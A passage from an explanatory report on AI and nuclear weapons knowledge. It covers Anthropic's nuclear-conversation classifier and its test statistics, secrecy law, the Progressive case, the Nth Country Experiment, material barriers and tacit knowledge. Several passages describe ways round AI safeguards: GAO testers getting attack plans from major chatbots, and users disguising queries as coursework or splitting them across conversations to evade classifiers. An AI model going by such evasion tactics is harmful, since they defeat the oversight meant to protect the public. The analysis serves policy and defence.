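Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that sorts conversations as they happen. The classifier detects worrying conversations rather than secrets, so it could pick out someone working toward a weapon even if Claude had no secrets to reveal. This partly answers Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute.

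Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, from examples the NNSA provided. It made more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the agency's comments and repeated the process.

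These repetitions probably improved the classifier, but they make its final scores harder to trust. Anthropic does not say whether it measured those scores on new prompts. If it reused prompts that had guided earlier adjustments, the scores are likely to be higher than they would be on new ones.

### What the test results imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures support a much weaker conclusion than Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

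Anthropic did not publish the numbers of concerning and harmless prompts, but its three percentages are enough to work out the mix. The classifier flagged no harmless prompts, so all its mistakes were concerning prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, which was 3.8% of all prompts, so the concerning share was 3.8 divided by 5.2, or about 73%. A set of 300 would have about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

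The detection rate is a fairly reliable measure of performance on prompts like these, since a sample of 220 puts the true figure between 91% and 97%. The perfect score on harmless prompts is much less informative. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only error rates above about 4%.

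In real use almost every conversation is harmless, so a rate of 4% may be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose people hold a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are concerning. (Both numbers are invented.) The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of harmless conversations it also flagged would depend on its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

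| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 40,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

Anthropic's test cannot distinguish these four classifiers. With the worst, reviewers would read hundreds of harmless conversations for each one that deserved attention, and might soon stop reading carefully. The best would be an excellent tool. To rule out false-positive rates above 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error, and about 30,000 to rule out rates above 0.01%.

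The overall accuracy of 96%, which Axios and FedScoop reported, is the least useful of the three figures because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 27% on Anthropic's test and 99.99% on the million imaginary conversations.

Anthropic could catch some of the missed prompts by making the classifier more sensitive, but it would then flag more harmless conversations too. How much that matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the system blocks the answer, a false positive stops a student from finishing an assignment. If it only sends the conversation for review, the student may never notice, but reviewers have more conversations to read.

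### From test prompts to real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had renewed public attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that it could correct these mistakes by using hierarchical summarisation to review several flagged conversations together, because the extra context made it clear that people were discussing current events. A developer can make corrections like this while the model is in use, which is a practical advantage over a pretraining filter.

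A second check could also greatly reduce the base-rate problem. If it cleared 99% of the false flags in the top row of the table and kept all the real ones, about 400 false flags would remain, and roughly one flag in five would be real. But it only examines flagged conversations, so it cannot recover the concerning ones that the classifier missed, and it may wrongly clear some that the classifier caught. It also requires looking more closely at the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, which removal does not.

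Anthropic's example of a success in real traffic comes from its own red teamers, who did not know about the classifier. They were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing, and the classifier flagged them. In one respect this is better evidence than the artificial prompts, because nobody wrote these with the classifier in mind. Still, a deliberately concerning prompt is probably easier to spot than the questions of a patient attacker, who might present them as coursework and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's announcement gives no count of genuine attempts that the classifier caught, and the company has no easy way to count those the classifier missed.

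The announcement also doesn't state what percentage of traffic the classifier covers, which matters as much as its accuracy. If Anthropic monitored a randomly chosen tenth of conversations, the classifier would flag only about 9.5% of the concerning ones. Someone seriously trying to make a weapon would probably need many conversations, though, and the chance of at least one flag in 20 would be about 86%. This calculation treats each conversation as a separate chance of detection, which likely overstates the chance of a flag, since a person who finds a wording the classifier misses can keep using it.

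### One company's safeguard

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses it. The Forum's January 2026 update lists classifiers and the removal of information from models as two possible safeguards, but does not report that any other member had adopted Anthropic's tool. According to the update, there is substantial uncertainty about which further measures are needed and which industry should take them. Wider use may still come, since the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards for nuclear and radiological risks. Until then, anyone who fears Anthropic's monitoring can use a different chatbot, just as an attacker can avoid a filtered model.

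A classifier also needs upkeep. The NNSA's indicators may go out of date as models become able to help in new ways, and Anthropic would need the agency's cooperation to revise them. That cooperation became uncertain on 27 February 2026, when the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possibility that the order would affect the agency's work with the company. The order does not necessarily prevent the NNSA from advising on the safety of Anthropic's products, and it is unclear whether the joint work has continued. Still, a dispute over military use of Claude could have cut Anthropic off from the specialists who wrote the indicators. It would not have affected a filter,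 which is not needed after the model has been trained.

### Where monitoring fails

Developers cannot enforce output safeguards on weights that users have downloaded. A developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier alongside it, but users can leave the classifier off. Only companies that host their models can rely on the third position, and even they have to prevent theft. For this reason, Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include security controls on its weights. States could do the most with the model's knowledge, and they are probably also the most capable thieves, so monitoring is least dependable against them.

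Safeguards can also fail on the developer's own servers. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained feasible attack plans. None of the plans were nuclear or radiological. Anthropic responded that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can be defeated, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

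Nuclear sites rely on the same principle, which their security staff call defence in depth. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as making an attacker overcome several independent barriers. AI safeguards may not be independent, because a request that looks enough like coursework to get past refusal training may well get past a classifier too. If each safeguard missed one harmful request in 20 and their mistakes were unrelated, only one request in 400 would get past both, but more would if they tended to miss the same requests.

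Removal would be a more independent layer because it fails in different circumstances. A model that never learned the answer can't give it to a user who disguises the question, and a classifier might notice a user who pastes in the missing document. Supporters of the third position could therefore accept removing the few specific findings that hardly any honest user needs, while still objecting to a rough filter that deletes the surrounding science.

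## How much nuclear weapons knowledge is already public

The basic principles of nuclear weapons are public, and there is good evidence that a small team of able physicists could work out a crude design from public sources. There is little evidence that tested modern designs are public, and the US government goes to great lengths to keep them secret. A common claim is that everything about the bomb is already on the internet, while sceptics of removal say that the important secrets are not. Both can be partly true, because they refer to different kinds of knowledge.

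### Secret from the moment of creation

Most official secrets in the United States become secret when an authorized official classifies them, but information about nuclear weapons is secret by default until officials declassify it. In *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2022) traces this arrangement to a 1946 debate in Congress. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, argued that there was "no secret" to keep because the bomb rested on research that was published before the war and that any country with a good laboratory could repeat. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act reflected this view and contained almost no secrecy provisions. Then General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, leaked news of a small Soviet spy ring in Canada. McMahon's committee responded by adding a broad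 new category of secret, Restricted Data, with severe penalties for disclosure.

Legislators also worried that the new Atomic Energy Commission would keep extending its own secrecy, so they made Restricted Data as wide a category as possible, covering "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, and allowed the commission only to narrow it. Information that fits the definition is restricted as soon as it exists, and an official reviewing a document only has to identify it. Officials later took "all data" literally and applied it to people with no connection to the government, which is why the category became known as "born secret". If Wellerstein came up with a bomb design at home, he would in theory have to guard it or risk prison (until 1969, the maximum penalty was death).

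The doctrine survives in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until a DOE director rules on it. Private work gets some extra protection. Under the Code's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (Restricted Data and two related categories), only the Energy Secretary or the deputy can classify it, and they must do so in writing. The department must then tell the public that it has made a decision, but not what the information is. This last happened in 2001, according to *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), an issue of Steven Aftergood's newsletter Secrecy News for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

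Nobody knows whether the courts would uphold the doctrine against a private citizen. Wellerstein reports that the DOE and its predecessors have generally avoided testing it in court. They have used the doctrine to encourage journalists, academics and companies to cooperate, and prosecutors have relied on the Espionage Act against actual spies.

Legal status is therefore a poor guide for developers deciding what a filter should delete. A fact can appear on thousands of web pages and still be legally secret, and a page by a private author has no classification stamp for a filter to detect.

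### The basic principles

Government rules treat most of the underlying science as public. DOE officials presume that physics, engineering and other basic science are unclassified. They presume the same of civilian reactor technology other than enrichment, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how countries produce nuclear material. Officials must also consider whether information is so widely known that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. They cannot classify information if they have significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

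Deliberate releases have made much more nuclear information public. In 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Energy Secretary, began what Aftergood considers the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the government first described how the atomic bomb was made in 1945. O'Leary released a complete list of US nuclear tests and their yields, the size of US fissile material stocks, and most of the secret research on inertial confinement fusion, which usually uses lasers. Historians, environmentalists, arms controllers and fusion scientists had each wanted different information, and Aftergood notes that plenty of classified technical data interested none of them. The releases listed here were not weapon designs, so the volume of declassified paper is a poor measure of how much design knowledge is public.

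For decades the hydrogen bomb was the main exception. It gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb, "this time we have a real secret to protect." In 1979 the US government went to court to protect that secret but lost control of it.

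### United States v. Progressive

Early that year Howard Morland, an anti-war activist and freelance writer, finished an article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, the Wisconsin magazine he wrote it for, asked the DOE to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

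On 26 March, Judge Warren blocked publication of the article's technical passages in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that some of the information was scattered across public sources, but found that no public text correctly described the type of design the United States used. Bethe gave evidence for the government to the same effect. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid approaches that don't work. To show how long a simple mistake can last, he cited a French team in the 1930s that left something seemingly elementary out of its work on chain reactions, which no other physicist noticed for about a year.

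Warren's reasoning also resembles the argument for removal as insurance. If a court wrongly silences a magazine, a later court can correct the error, but wrongly letting it publish, he wrote, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The DOE classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government then abandoned the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on 1 October, and the article appeared in November.

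Wellerstein adds that the government accidentally released a lot of classified information during the case. The appeal judges seemed inclined to think the born-secret doctrine might be unconstitutional, but the case ended before they could rule. The government's attempt to suppress the article lent it credibility, and Morland's account is now the standard public picture of a hydrogen bomb.

Warren and the Argonne physicists disagreed about how much was public before the trial, and both may have been partly right. The pieces could all have been in print even if nobody outside the weapons programme had publicly put them together correctly. The disagreement no longer matters for AI training data, because the general idea has been in print for decades. But Morland published a concept, which is far less detailed than a set of engineering drawings.

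### From principles to a crude design

The best evidence that principles can lead to a design comes from a secret US government experiment. In the early 1960s officials worried about an "Nth country", the next state to try to get the bomb. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far such a country could get without secrets. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes the laboratory's question, which concerned "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" who had only unclassified technology to work with.

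The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University. They could use open literature and unclassified computing help, but nothing classified. The laboratory gave them security clearances anyway, because the law would treat any design they produced as secret. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression could not reveal that they were close to the answer.

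The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. In April 1967 Dobson and Selden put their final design through a "hypothetical test", and then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and the weapons laboratories. A State Department notice for one briefing said the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

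This is strong evidence that talented physicists could produce a credible design without secrets, using the literature of the 1960s. It is much weaker evidence about what a terrorist group or a lone amateur could do. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory was selective, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

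The experiment also ended with a paper design that nobody built. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops, and the money to produce fissile material, which was the largest expense. The experiment therefore tested only design, one of several stages at which a real programme could fail.

The claim that the physicists used only open sources needs some qualification. They worked inside a weapons laboratory and recorded what they thought were possible security leaks, both there and in published work. The DOE has deleted the details and the full conclusions, so outsiders cannot judge how much any leaks helped. However, the three years they took may overstate the difficulty. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain pointed out in a critique of the experiment that the physicists had chosen the more scientifically appealing problem, while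 a real government might have cared more about quick results.

Dobson and Selden presumably spent much of their time finding the relevant literature and working out how it fitted together, and a language model could speed up both. A filter aimed at weapons documents would leave much of the general science the two physicists used.

### The Iraqi documents

Governments also publish weapons information by mistake. In March 2006 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence began posting captured Iraqi documents on a public website. Several members of Congress had urged it to, including one who said it was still unclear what had happened to Iraq's illicit weapons.

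The first warning came within weeks, in April, when the head of the UN inspection body for Iraq complained about a document on chemical weapons, according to Kerr's *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*. Negroponte's office removed the document about a week later. The rest of the site stayed up until 2 November, when the office suspended access after the *New York Times* asked about nuclear documents. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, had discussed their concerns among themselves but had not yet warned the United States.

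Experts disagreed about how much harm the site had done. Weapons experts said it contained a basic guide to building an atomic bomb, according to VOA, and arms control officials told the *Times* that some of the information went beyond what was available elsewhere. Aftergood (2006) was sceptical in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, pointing out that people had made similar claims about one disclosure after another since the 1940s, although the basics of building a bomb had long been public. This is hard to settle without a security clearance, because it depends on comparing the documents with what is still secret.

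Whoever was right about the harm, the episode suggests that an AI developer's staff are unlikely to recognise such material. Officials in a government with its own weapons laboratories had checked the documents and cleared them for release by mistake. The site was open for more than seven months, so anyone could have copied its contents, and a later web crawl could have collected those copies. There is no public evidence that any of them reached an AI company's training data.

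### Tested modern designs

The Iraqi documents concerned work done before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq never completed a bomb. Even if the documents were as sensitive as the critics feared, they could not have contained a tested Iraqi design.

The physicists at Livermore thought their own design was credible without a test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Morland's article explained the idea behind the hydrogen bomb, but did not include the results of decades of test explosions.

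The US government still guards those results. Its rules presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired weapons, are secret. Heavy redaction does not prove that nothing has become public, and some of it may achieve little. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein said it was easy to doubt that all the "tiny redactions" together had much effect on proliferation, but he still saw value in some of the explicit information that governments keep secret.

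Spies have obtained some of this information, but that does not make it public. Wellerstein mentions the Cox Report, a 1990s congressional inquiry, which argued that looser secrecy had let China steal information on advanced thermonuclear weapons. A government that steals a design has strong reasons to keep it secret too, so the theft may help it build a weapon without adding to the text an AI company could collect.

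The main evidence on the other side is a 2006 article by Aftergood, in which he wrote that the FAS does not publish detailed blueprints of functional nuclear weapons, "though such records can be found in the public domain". He did not say how old or complete they were, and a design can be functional without being modern. He also accepted that there are still nuclear weapons secrets. The sceptics of removal are therefore probably right that the web text used to train a model does not contain a complete modern design, but they would be wrong to conclude that it contains nothing useful to a weapons programme.

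### The compilation problem

The government argued in its case against *The Progressive* that it could classify public information if the facts became dangerous "when drawn together, synthesized and collated". This is known as the compilation problem, where pieces of information that are harmless separately can become sensitive once someone assembles them.

In FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Arvin Quist addresses the objection that an enemy can collect the same unclassified facts. Quist, who wrote a guide to security classification for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, distinguishes mechanical collection from expert selection. A clerk who alphabetizes public names and addresses adds no knowledge, and Quist thinks a list of unclassified facts made this way should stay unclassified. An expert who picks the reliable facts out of a large and confusing literature adds judgement,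 which may itself deserve protection.

The DOE seems to have applied similar reasoning to the Nth Country Experiment. The physicists were supposed to use only open publications, yet the department has withheld their entire bibliography. Someone who had it would know which publications three capable people found useful and could skip much of the search. Warren made the same point about Morland, who needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions.

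Not every agency uses Quist's standard for classifying compilations. A NASA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Compilation* (2013), allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals a sensitive relationship that the separate items do not. Such a rule can be hard to apply. In a hypothetical case from Quist, the location of one missile silo is unclassified and a list of all 500 is secret, but nobody can say how many locations make a list secret.

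Pretraining filters have a similar difficulty because they usually judge one document at a time, as Chen and colleagues' classifier did. Such a filter might well catch an article like Morland's, which already brings the information together. It would probably pass a physics textbook, an engineering paper and a retired scientist's memoir, even if together they revealed something that none of them did alone. The model would then train on all three. Whether it could connect them depends on its abilities, but it would have processed far more of the literature than any human reader.

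Classification officials have faced this problem with paper documents. The Defense Department marks each paragraph of a secret document separately, but the DOE does not do this for Restricted Data. One reason, according to Quist, is that a paragraph's sensitivity can depend on what the other paragraphs contain.

Judging documents in combination quickly becomes unmanageable. One million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and a dangerous combination might need more than two documents. Software could narrow the search to documents on related subjects, but someone would still have to know which combinations matter. A stricter filter would not solve the problem either, because the pieces of a dangerous combination may be ordinary science that a developer wants to keep.

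Quist describes a narrower approach, which people who classify information sometimes call the keystone principle. If a body of information is secret, at least one part of it must be secret too, or anyone could assemble the whole from public sources. A developer could apply this by deleting a few crucial findings and leaving the surrounding science alone. However, to choose those findings, the developer would need to know how the whole fits together, and for nuclear weapons that may require classified knowledge. The method also works only if the deleted findings are hard to find elsewhere.

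Monitoring may also miss a user who collects information in pieces. In a case about the readiness of US Army units, a district court observed that people could get around the Army's objection to releasing a complete list by asking for the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court later sided with the Army, but a chatbot user can try the same tactic by asking for each piece in a separate conversation and putting the answers together offline. A classifier that checks only one conversation at a time may not flag any of them.

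## Whether material or knowledge is the harder obstacle

Someone with all the public information about nuclear weapons would still need fissile material. Terrorist groups cannot make it, so for them material is clearly a harder obstacle than knowledge. A government can make its own, which depends partly on knowledge and organisation. The need for material is therefore a much stronger argument against removing weapons knowledge from models when the concern is terrorist groups than when it is states.

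### How hard the material is to get

The National Academies committee, which reviewed classified information, found that non-state groups cannot make weapons-usable material. A group would have to steal it or receive it from one of the 22 countries that hold some. Governments therefore know which stocks to protect, and the committee urged the United States to make securing or eliminating civilian stocks a core national security goal.

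This barrier needs constant political effort, and that effort has weakened. International summits on nuclear security ended in 2016, and work on eliminating civilian stocks has slowed since. Russia used to be an important partner in securing material, but the committee now considers it a destabilising influence. Civilian plutonium stocks have grown since 2020.

The best public data on theft and smuggling come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its member states reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14% involved nuclear material, and that category includes uranium that can't be used in a bomb. The IAEA thinks 359 of the incidents, or nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking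 or malicious use. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material amounted to grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. The typical trafficker was an opportunist with little planning or technical skill, and some sellers offered fakes.

These figures cover only what governments noticed and chose to report. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any. The IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting. It does not know how many illicit sales have succeeded, and a few cases in the past decade looked better organised than the rest. The data are good evidence that no regular market in bomb material exists, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a single well-planned theft.

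Analysts have long disagreed about what would happen after such a theft. *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Wier and Bunn, 2006) examined the physics and concluded that a nuclear attack would be one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt. But it saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with enough material would fail.

The political scientist John Mueller, a prominent critic of such warnings, considers the chance of a terrorist bomb vanishingly small. He thinks people have greatly exaggerated both al-Qaeda's interest in one and its ability to get one. A 2006 review essay in the *Journal of Conflict Studies* also concluded that two studies of the time greatly exaggerated the threat of a terrorist-built bomb, but it called the threat too serious for complacency.

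Wier and Bunn disagree with Mueller partly because their warning applies to a group that already has the material, while Mueller is judging the whole plot. They also disagree about how hard it would be to build the bomb, and a model might help at that stage. Some weapons specialists think even the crudest bomb is harder to make than it sounds, because so much depends on workmanship. If they are right, a group would need a good tutor more, but less of what it needed would be in any document that a developer could delete.

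Recent work on AI has mostly accepted that material is the main barrier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) think a non-state group might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public, so they call access to material the main bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) agrees, and suggests that it may make more sense to test and strengthen security at nuclear sites than to concentrate on what AI models can do. AI companies have an interest in that conclusion, since it leaves much of the work to others, but the nuclear security specialists at the Forum's workshops, who had no such interest, also stressed guarding the material.

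The sceptics' argument is weaker if a model could also help a group get the material, for example by piecing together public information about a nuclear site, as the workshop specialists feared. Lackner and Kara report that the specialists expected AI to help mainly with choosing targets and planning attacks. Some experts replied that older software could also sift large amounts of data, and an attacker would probably still have to physically enter the most dangerous sites.

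A filter for weapon design would not prevent this kind of help, because the useful facts are about particular buildings and organisations. Regulators could publish less about nuclear sites, or developers could keep regulators' documents out of training data, although the Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how well data filtering works. There is little evidence so far that models help novices with this stage. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, access to a model did not materially improve nuclear smuggling plans.

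### What removal would be worth to a group's victims

Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of getting fissile material. If it succeeds, it has a 10% chance of turning the material into a working device without an AI model and a 20% chance with one. Suppose also that removing weapons knowledge from the model undoes a third of that increase, because the model still knows general physics and the group can still find documents itself.

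| | Chance of getting material | Chance of then making a working device | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unfiltered model | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Model after removal | 1 in 1,000 | about 17% | about 1.7 in 10,000 |

The model doubles the risk no matter how scarce the material is. But scarcity affects how much removal is worth. With these numbers, removal would prevent one attack for every 30,000 years that such a group kept trying. If material were a thousand times harder to get, removal would prevent one every 30 million years.

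Removing the knowledge lowers the risk in the example from 2 in 10,000 to about 1.7 in 10,000, a cut of one-sixth. Better security would lower it by the same amount if it made the group one-sixth less likely to get the material. That might be easier or harder than building a good filter, but it would work against a group using any model or none.

Better knowledge doesn't help a group that has no material, and almost every group has none in almost every year. This is compatible with the table. If a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining material each year, then on average its knowledge makes no difference in 999 years out of 1,000 and matters a great deal in the other. If a nuclear-armed state collapsed and lost control of its stocks, several groups might obtain material in the same year.

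The example also treats the two stages as unrelated, which is probably wrong. A group able to rob a guarded nuclear site or win a government's help has probably recruited some specialists too, so the model would add less than the table suggests. But a helpful model might also encourage a group to seek material. The National Academies had the same concern about technical information online. If that encouragement raised the chance of obtaining material from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000, the yearly risk would be 3 in 10,000.

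A real plot would have many more than two stages, which is a good reason to think success unlikely. With ten stages and a 50% chance of success at each, the plot would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. But a longer plot also gives a model more places to help. If a model raised the chance to 60% at nine of the ten stages, but didn't help with getting the material, the plot would be about five times as likely to succeed. A filter for nuclear weapons text would affect only one or two of those nine stages, since most of the others would involve things like money, transport and secrecy.

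### States that make their own material

Most nonproliferation policy tries to stop governments from getting the technology to make fissile material. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that this had probably stopped working. He studied the gas centrifuge, the machine that most would-be nuclear states have used to enrich uranium.

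The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and the technology has hardly changed since, while ordinary countries have become better at engineering. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He believed nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

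MIT News summarised the finding that existing controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. A secret centrifuge plant is also extremely hard to detect. Kemp therefore wanted governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins pointed out that American nuclear specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. He doubted that one article would settle the matter.

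Kemp's argument weakens the case that the difficulty of getting material makes knowledge irrelevant. If a state can build the machines that produce the material, it mainly needs engineers, money and time, and a model could save it some of each. But his argument also counts against removal. He believes most governments can already build the machines without help, so a model would add little, and removal is a supply-side control like the ones he thinks have failed.

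Removal could still matter if a model helped a state succeed sooner. A government that could eventually build centrifuges on its own might do so years earlier with good advice. The value of removal then depends on what usually delays such programmes and whether a model can help overcome it.

### Skill that documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They thought the world could uninvent the bomb in a limited sense, because if all the experienced designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

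*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* retells the history for newspaper readers. Before the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full support, but copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb they were trying to copy.

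Tacit knowledge explains only part of the Soviet delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war also took a massive effort. They accept, too, that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Their argument is therefore strongest for sophisticated weapons.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis adds two cases. When the United States opened its second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. They were deliberately trying new kinds of design, however, so this was not a pure test of copying. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan plans for a bomb in 1982, along with enough material for two. Dennis thinks this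 barely sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme rather than stopping it, and that the delay is valuable because it gives other governments time to respond. A slower programme is also harder to hide. Suppose foreign intelligence had a 10% chance of discovering a programme in any year (another invented figure). A ten-year programme would have a 35% chance of staying hidden until the end, and a six-year programme would have a 53% chance.

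### Can a chatbot teach it?

Much of what people call tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has recorded yet, though if documents do leave out the skill that matters most, the debate about removal concerns the less important part of the problem. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers kept losing centrifuges even though they had plenty of information and all the materials they needed. They lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before they traced the fault to a small assembly mistake. The head of Iran's nuclear agency then talked about the failures on television. Knowledge that had come only from experience was now in a transcript, which a model could learn from unless developers filtered it out of the training data.

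Even then, a filter might not help much. A model with good general knowledge of machinery could suggest likely causes of such a fault without having read about the Iranian case. The engineers would still have to check each suggestion, but they could find the cause sooner. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove a lot of ordinary engineering knowledge from the model, which no company is likely to do.

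Some skills are hard to acquire even with this kind of help. Weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even their large simulation programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Turning an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer took about ten years, according to Dennis, and the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. They learned partly from the results of secret tests, which are not available to a model trained on public text. An advanced model's reasoning might replace some of their judgement, but the interviews took place long before such models existed, so they cannot settle the question.

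A model could also change how a state trains its staff. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost always used their own scientists and sent many of the first generation abroad to study. The mass recruitment of former Soviet weapon scientists that Western governments feared in the 1990s never happened, although Dennis mentions an apparent exception, a former Soviet specialist who seems to have instructed Iranian engineers. When scientists study abroad, other countries have a chance to notice, and Carrigan wanted governments to tell the IAEA which foreign scientists were training where. A model that replaced part of a foreign education would leave much less evidence, particularly if the government ran it on its own computers.

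### Estimates of what AI adds

Few researchers have tried to estimate how AI might affect the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) treat the question as a race between tools that help a state build a bomb secretly and tools that help others discover the effort. They think language models could reduce the need for tacit knowledge by guiding less experienced staff through difficult work.

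Their calculation assumes that about ten advanced countries could start a secret programme and that each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any year, which works out to one attempt every 20 years on average. The chance that an attempt stays secret depends on the gap between the tools for detecting secret programmes and the tools that help them. Detection starts well ahead and improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis, while the tools that help secret programmes improve more steadily. If *R* is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*).

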